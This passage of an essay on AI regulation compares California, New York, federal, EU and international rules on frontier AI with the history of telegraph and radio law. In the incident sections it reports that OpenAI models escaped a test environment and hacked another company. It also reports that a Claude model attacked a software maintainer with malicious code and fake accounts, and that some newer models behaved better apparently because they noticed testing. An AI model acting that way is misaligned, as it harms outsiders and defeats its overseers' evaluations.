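*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) finds the California and New York laws almost identical in many places. Both require large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, to review it every year, and to publish a report before they release a new model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent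 danger of death or serious injury.

The California and New York laws give the state different ways to get information. California's protects employees who report safety concerns, which New York's does not. New York instead requires large developers to register with its Department of Financial Services every two years. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened and that the law's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A first violation can cost up to $1 million.

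All three laws are binding, or will be in January, but it is less clear that a working regulator will enforce them. Companies send California and New York summaries of their risk assessments, not the test results, and Kwon and Casper find that neither law gives the state an independent way to check the summaries. Illinois tries to address this by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but these do not start until 2028. It is the first state to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

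### Congress has bills but no law

The federal government acted sooner than the states, but its rule did not last. In October 2023 President Joe Biden used an emergency law on defence production to order companies to report to the government when they trained very large models. President Donald Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Like Hoover's regulation of broadcasting, the order relied on an older law that Congress had not written for the purpose, but a new president ended it rather than a court.

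Congress has passed a law on one use of AI. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. By August 2026 the Senate had also passed a bill that would let victims sue, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Neither the act nor the bill sets rules for developing or testing powerful models.

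The bills that would do so are more advanced than they were a year ago. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a broad AI law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July they introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, whose requirements would depend on a developer's size. The sponsors' summary on Capitol Releases lists risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits.

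*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained such a model or started to, so a company could count as one before it releases anything.

House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One would impose transparency, incident-reporting and audit duties on advanced developers. This is presumably the FRONTIER Act, although LegiScan still listed that bill as pending in committee (LegiScan 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe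 models*).

Plans in both the House and the Senate would override state laws to some extent. The June House draft would have done so for three years, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want one national standard for transparency, audits and reporting on catastrophic risk. The Telegraph Act of 1866 gave Western Union something similar, and the Supreme Court later held that it overrode a local monopoly granted by Florida. The state rules now at stake are the only American ones that frontier developers currently have to obey. If Congress replaced them with weaker federal rules, it would fill the gap in federal law but reduce protection.

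### Models that stay inside the company

Product laws usually begin to apply when someone sells the product. But before selling a model, or without ever selling it, an AI company can use it to write software, analyse private data or help design the next model. Kwon and Casper cite the head of Anthropic, who said that AI wrote about 90 per cent of the company's code. Internal versions often have fewer safeguards than public ones, and they may be able to change the company's own systems. Regulators hear little about these versions because there are no customers to complain and no outside researchers to test them.

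The EU's AI Act does not clearly say whether it covers such models. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) goes through the provisions on each side:

- The Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service, and its definition includes supplying a system for the company's "own use". This suggests that internal use is covered.
- It exempts a system that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that speeding up work on commercial models should not qualify.
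- It also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service.

The paper concludes that internal use could bring a model under the Act unless the research exemption applies. Internal use of general-purpose models is harder to cover, because the Act mentions only placing them on the market. But its preamble treats a model as on the market once its maker builds it into a system that is in service. At the start of 2026, nobody had tested this reading.

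The exemption for testing may matter in the EU's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews reports that the case raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. If the exemption covers these models, a company could cause serious harm to others during work that the law treats as internal.

Even if the Act applies, the regulator may see little. The voluntary code that most companies would use to show compliance requires detailed reports only when a model goes on the market. For a model that a company keeps in-house, the AI Office would mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures, along with reports of serious incidents.

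Laws in California and New York cover developers' internal use of their own models. A developer's framework must address the catastrophic risks of that use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's controls. Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of those risks every quarter. They must review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. A model may change every day, and developers decide for themselves when it has changed enough to need a new disclosure.

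A federal bill introduced on the day California's governor signed SB 53 shows how easily a law can miss AI systems that companies keep in-house. It would have let the Department of Energy ask developers for their code, training data and models. But if a developer refused, the bill would have stopped it only from releasing a system outside the company. Officials would also have had to know which companies to ask, and they would have had no reason to ask a company with no public product.

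### Declarations between governments

No treaty limits what a frontier developer may train, use or release. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, but each state can choose how to apply it to private companies.

France has tried to bring governments and companies into one agreement. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The 1936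 convention on broadcasting and peace also lacked the countries whose conduct mattered most, but it did bind those that joined.

The United States and China have held their own talks on AI. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The channel could be useful without a treaty, since neither government can rely on AI companies to tell it about an accident in the other country, but it places no requirements on companies.

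China is also building its own wider forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The Next Web reports that 29 countries joined it in July 2026, and describes the plans as light on specifics. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. European states took more than fifteen years to get from their first two-country telegraph treaty to a general one, even with a working network of treaties to build on.

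### Which end points governments have reached

China had its first binding AI rule either before ChatGPT's release or within nine months of it, depending on how one counts. The EU had one within about two years, and its rules for the most capable models became enforceable 44 months after the release. In the United States, California took about three years. Four years after ChatGPT, Congress has yet to pass a law on frontier developers. It took six years to legislate on broadcasting, and would have to act by early 2029 to match that.

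Only China clearly has a working regulator, and only for services open to the public. The EU's AI Office comes close. It has strong legal powers and has begun to use them, but it has few people to test models and cannot yet count on seeing the most important ones. The American states depend on what companies tell them, at least until the Illinois audits begin. No country has a regulator that can reliably find out which models companies are using internally.

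China's measures could pass the ten-year test for a settled regime in August 2033 at the earliest, and the EU's Act in August 2034. The EU amended its Act before most of the high-risk rules took effect, but this need not restart the ten-year count as long as the Act remains in force. In the United States, the count could restart as soon as Congress agrees on a bill.

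## Which of the old triggers could work for advanced AI

By early December 2026, most of the pressures behind the telegraph and radio rules had some equivalent in AI. Models had attacked outside systems, rival companies were asking for regulation, and officials were worried about what private laboratories had discovered. None of this had led to a US federal law on frontier developers or a treaty that limits what they can build.

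### Who suffers when a model does harm

Most American radio stations kept to their agreed hours in the early 1920s, partly because a station that broadcast outside them ruined its own signal as well as its rival's.

AI incidents have mostly hurt people and companies other than the developer. The two OpenAI models that escaped from a test environment in July 2026 hacked another company. The incident may still hurt OpenAI through bad publicity or the EU's investigation, but that harm is uncertain and would come later, whereas a developer that moves faster than its rivals can benefit immediately.

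A threat to encryption, the mathematical scrambling that protects online banking and private messages, comes closer to radio interference because AI developers depend on encryption too. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models. Both companies plan to move their systems to newer encryption by the middle of 2027 instead of several years later. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

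Losing control of a very capable model would also hurt its developer. In a memo of 30 November, quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warned that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". A company that believes this has good reason to want every developer to slow down, but it gains little by slowing down alone.

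### Voluntary pauses

Anthropic has slowed down slightly on its own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, confirmed on 30 November that the company had pushed back its frontier model releases and delayed the training of its next model by six weeks.

A joint pause is legally risky because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. Amodei published a call for oversight on 12 September, and Altman agreed within hours. Nine days later, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers. The European telegraph union could stop its members from undercutting each other because the members were governments. Companies that want to slow down together have a practical reason to ask Congress to order a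 pause, since that would be much easier to defend in court.

On 29 September the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House to "self-police". Industries have sometimes policed themselves seriously. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American nuclear companies took nine months to set up an institute that inspects their plants and compares their performance. But that institute worked alongside a federal regulator that could close a plant, and the AI accord has no such regulator behind it.

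### Markets and chips

The threat of exclusion from the London radio conference helped persuade the Senate to act in 1912 because American ships needed foreign stations and the United States had a treaty to join.

The EU can already exclude a company, since its AI Office can order a model off the European market. A developer that wants European customers has reason to comply. But it could still sell the model elsewhere and might be able to keep using it internally, because the AI Act is unclear about internal use.

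Governments could use the supply of chips to put pressure on whole countries, because training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, notes that the American government already restricts exports of this hardware to preserve the country's lead. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several of them propose using chips as a bargaining tool. In one proposal, "Chips for Peace", participating states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI, and restrict supplies to states that stayed out.

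That plan would work much as the threat of exclusion from London did, because a state could get the chips by accepting the rules. Under existing export controls, states can't get chips by signing a treaty on frontier AI, because none exists. Rivals may also doubt that the offer is fair. Hatz cites a study of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal after the Second World War to put atomic energy under international control. The study concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it appeared to lock in American dominance.

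Inspectors can count chips more easily than software, but chips give off no radiation to detect, and governments cannot use chip controls to recall a model once its developer has published it. The United States also does most of the excluding, so chip controls are unlikely to push Congress to pass a law the way the withdrawn invitation pushed the Senate to act.

### Incidents without a disaster

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and with its cyber safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, states that no harm resulted.

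The institute's researchers then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked no less often, although when asked separately it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real use.

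Nobody died in this incident or in OpenAI's, and neither has produced a law. VandeHei and Allen counted eleven weeks without new legislation between Amodei's September essay and their column of 2 December. It is too early to conclude that the incidents failed as focusing events. Congress took 17 months to pass the Ship Act after the Republic disaster of 1909, and 17 months from July 2026 is December 2027.

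The incidents have already changed what campaigners ask for. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft, written before a summer of rogue AI incidents and employees' warnings, and argues that Congress should now aim higher.

### The disputed pause in code-breaking research

The encryption discoveries got a faster response. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) had been warning the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The developers had not broken the encryption in general use, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Private talks had been going on since the summer.

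Accounts of what the government did next conflict. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times story, based on people familiar with the matter, that the agency had asked the two companies to stop this research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the NSA. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but attributes it to the Trump administration and could not establish whether every company complied. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the agency disputed the stories on 8 December. In their joint statement, the companies announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

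The companies warned the government, and in early December the NSA publicly urged organisations to change their encryption. A government acted within months because of what a model could do, before the model had done any damage. The NSA could understand the warning at once because it had employed code-breakers for decades, and the replacement standards already existed. The sinking of the Titanic likewise led quickly to a radio law because a bill was ready.

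Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind the replacement standards. The attack would need an impractical amount of computing, but it worried cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the US government has the staff and information of a working regulator, but outsiders cannot check what rules it applies or whether it applies them equally.

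The arrangement also resembles Hoover's regulation of broadcasting, which relied more on cooperation than on legal power. Congress has passed no law on frontier developers, so the administration presumably depends on the companies' consent or on older statutes. A developer that refused a request could end up testing the administration's powers in court, as Zenith tested Hoover's in 1926. The Zenith case led to a law within ten months, partly because both houses had already passed bills.

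### Companies that ask for rules

AI developers have repeatedly asked for regulation. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published a plan. All three wanted independent testing and an American-led body, but they disagreed about the federal government's role.

They asked again on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. Amodei suggested mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the laboratories. Under his proposal, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could be given authority to block training or releases. Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Each laboratory would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold.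 Hassabis backed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Large developers can absorb the fixed cost of audits because they sell a single family of models, but a small firm with many custom models cannot. Hazlett gives a similar account of the Radio Act of 1927, in which established broadcasters accepted a public duty in return for protection from newcomers. The charge of capture is weaker against a bill like the FRONTIER Act, which sets a high computing threshold and scales its requirements to a developer's size. But such thresholds leave out small models, which also worry safety advocates because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

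AI companies have also been less specific about the rules they want than the broadcasters were. In 1925 the National Association of Broadcasters gave Congress a legal test for granting licences, and a version of it ended up in the law. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found that their proposals varied and lacked clear rules.

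Asking for regulation doesn't guarantee it either. In September, neither President Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). A month later, Curi's *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026) reported that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and that they were becoming a political liability. Hoover's conferences began asking for a radio law in 1922, but Congress passed one only after the existing system collapsed.

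### Anthropic's leaked bill

One company did write out its proposal in full. On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim compares it with the FRONTIER Act:

- Both would require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft set no standards or licences for evaluators, who could certify themselves.
- To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would cause, but the draft did not tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.
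- Both would override state laws on frontier AI. Anthropic's draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.
- The Commerce Department could never set its own standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.
- The draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, on models that escape containment, and on the risks of using AI to automate AI research.

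Under Anthropic's proposal, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Republic disaster, which prompted the first American radio law, killed six people.

Safety advocates attacked the draft, and *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described a company known for promoting safety as now on the defensive. Anthropic would rewrite part of the text, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft turned older proposals into legislative language. Some ideas, including Amodei's on pacing, were so recent that the company was still working out whether they could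 become law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that a circulated bill shows what a company is willing to settle for, and found these terms unacceptable.

Hazlett's theory fits the draft poorly. It predicts that established firms will want a regulator strong enough to keep newcomers out, but this draft would have created a weak one. The Radio Act of 1912 is a better precedent. A wireless company had warned against giving an official the power to refuse licences, and the act left the secretary of the same department without it. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, similarly concluded that Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone.

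Six weeks after the leak, Amodei called for a power to block training or releases, which went well beyond the draft. If Congress had already passed the draft, adding that power would have taken another act of Congress.

### Users and employees

British merchants and newspapers campaigned for twelve years to get the telegraph companies out of the business. AI customers have less reason to organise against frontier developers, because the most serious risks of AI do not take the form of high prices or late messages.

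Employees may matter more than customers, because they see models that outsiders cannot. VandeHei and Allen report that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. Telegraph clerks had no comparable knowledge to offer Parliament. California's law protects employees who report safety concerns, so regulators could learn things from them that they would otherwise miss.

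### Wheeler's case for acting early

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the FCC, has used the history of networks to argue for acting on AI soon. In Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI*, written before ChatGPT, he advises governments to regulate a technology's effects on people rather than the technology itself. He says the United States did this with railroads, regulating rates and worker safety instead of tracks and switches. He also thinks AI gives governments less time than earlier technologies did, such as the spindle of the first Industrial Revolution, which took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe.

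His later Brookings essay, *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026), is about control of markets. Telephone companies had to carry other people's traffic without discrimination, which helped the early internet grow on their lines. He now sees a few companies gaining control of the chips, cloud computing and models that other businesses need, and wants rules on access before that control becomes hard to reverse.

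The American telegraph supports the second argument. Congress could have kept Morse's line cheaply in 1845, but did not regulate the rates charged to the public until 1910. The advice to regulate effects fits the history of radio less well. The 1912 Act limited wavelengths, power and how quickly a spark could fade, because those features of the equipment caused the interference. A rule that addresses only effects may also come too late if a model's first serious effect is a catastrophe. Wheeler was less concerned about this because he thought machines with humanlike intelligence were not on the horizon.

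### The argument over warning shots

Many people who work on AI governance expect a "warning shot", an incident bad enough to alarm governments but not so bad that they cannot recover from it. The usual example is the nuclear accident at Chernobyl in April 1986. Within five months, states had agreed on two binding conventions on reporting and responding to such accidents. Fallout had crossed borders, nobody doubted where it came from, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had experts who could draft treaties. After an accident with the same severity rating at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011, governments agreed only on a non-binding plan.

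Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks it is a mistake to count on such events. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025), Elmore imagines an AI that kills several thousand patients in intensive care. Hospitals blame power cuts or faulty updates, and by the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has moved on. Elmore thinks an event works as a warning only if people already know it would be a sign of danger, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next.

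The Titanic passes this test on the problem of sleeping operators. Bryan's shipwreck had already drawn attention to the problem, the Californian's operator was asleep, and the remedy was to hire a second operator. It passes less well on the blame placed on amateurs, which rested on a confused afternoon of false reports. The July test incident mostly fails, because people disagree about what it means. Some may see a model that attacked a stranger, and others a test with the safeguards switched off. A reader's comment under Elmore's post quotes the writer Gwern, who argued that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation".

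Another objection is that a warning may point to the wrong danger. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that any disaster people survive would probably come from a fairly weak system, so developers could answer that a more capable model would have avoided the mistake. The supplement also points out that governments did not ban research on making viruses more dangerous after Covid-19, although many people suspected a laboratory leak. It accepts that a minor AI disaster could still lead to strong rules if officials had prepared them. It gives the example of the American government using the September 11 attacks to justify a war in Iraq that some officials already wanted.

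Others think governments don't need a disaster to act. They argue that public concern is already rising, that job losses could increase it, and that a loss of control over AI would threaten politicians themselves, so politicians have less reason to wait than they had with steamboats or drugs. They also point out that governments understood the atomic bomb's importance before anyone had exploded one. But the American government first responded by building the bomb. Hatz's review describes how scientists' early attempts to restrain the research had limited success, and serious proposals for international control came only near the end of the war and afterwards.

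The history of radio gives this view some support. European states agreed on the interconnection rule in 1906 and the first wavelength plan in 1926 without a disaster to prompt them. In both cases, most of those involved needed each other's cooperation, which is less true of AI developers.

### How much time there is

Some observers expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt, because organisations have to change how they work before a new tool is much use to them. Slow uptake among American firms up to 2025 gives this view some support. If they are right, the EU's postponed rules on AI in job applications and similar uses may still take effect before most of the harm occurs.

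People inside the laboratories often expect much less time. Hashim quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who thinks AI systems might be able to build better successors without human help as early as 2027. This is consistent with the evidence of slow adoption, because a developer can use a new model for its own research on the day it finishes training, while a hospital or a bank takes years to adopt one.

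If Clark is right, the history of radio is not reassuring. Congress passed the 1912 Act in 17 weeks only because it had spent years on earlier bills, and even the EU's postponement of its AI rules took eight months. Legal texts are also hard to keep current. A lawyer told the Senate in 1908 that the Berlin treaty was already out of date, and in 2026 Anthropic could not keep its own draft bill in line with its chief executive's proposals.

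At Stuttgart in 1857, governments partly solved this problem for the telegraph by putting permanent principles in a convention and technical rules in regulations they could easily amend. A federal AI law could do the same by letting an agency update its standards. Anthropic's draft would have prevented this and overridden the state laws that might have filled the gap.

### Hidden models and permanent harm

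Anyone with a receiver could hear an illegal radio station, but regulators learn about a model inside a company mainly if the company or an employee tells them. The NSA learned of the encryption warnings because the developers chose to report them, and a developer with more to hide could have kept quiet.

Radio interference also ended when the station causing it stopped transmitting. Copies of a published AI model cannot be recalled, and if encryption fails, someone who stored old messages can read them years later. Every telegraph and radio rule followed problems that societies could survive and correct. Collingridge's advice to choose arrangements that are easy to reverse may therefore matter more for AI than for radio.

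The small number of frontier developers is an advantage for regulators. The Federal Radio Commission had hundreds of stations to supervise and hardly any staff, whereas a few dozen specialists could get to know every leading AI laboratory. But a few large firms can also resist regulation more effectively than hundreds of small ones, as Western Union did for half a century. The advantage will shrink if more companies learn to build equally capable models.

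### What an analogy can support

Historical comparisons cannot be used to estimate how likely Congress is to act, because each technology developed only once. Hatz finds that they can still supply concepts, such as deterrence in the nuclear case, show what is likely to fail, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss because governments once took similar ones seriously. A comparison can do this even if the two technologies differ, and sometimes the differences are what we learn from.

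Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that the right model depends on how AI develops. Nuclear-style controls suit systems that are dangerous, expensive and dependent on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor. Internet-style governance suits systems that pose little risk. Dangerous but widely accessible AI is closer to genetic engineering. The telegraph and radio likewise fit some AI problems much better than others.

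| AI problem | Closest earlier case | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few companies controlling access to AI | Western Union; Marconi's stations | Good | Excluded businesses notice the harm and know whom to blame |
| Agents that break into other companies' systems | Damage to submarine cables | Partial | Victims are outsiders, and the harm crosses borders, but a model is harder to trace than a ship |
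| AI that can break encryption | Radio interference | Partial | Developers share the harm, but they can keep a discovery secret |
| Misuse of models that anyone can download | Unlicensed home-built radio sets in Britain | Poor | Britain could offer a cheap licence; nobody can recall the copies |
| Dangerous models that stay inside a company | None | Poor | Outsiders cannot detect them |
| Loss of control over a very capable model | None | Poor | There may be no chance to correct the first serious failure |

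For the last two problems, nuclear technology is probably the better guide, because governments monitored nuclear materials instead of waiting for accidents. They might monitor AI chips in the same way. But the states that agreed to nuclear controls had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, and governments have no comparable shared evidence of the dangers of advanced AI.
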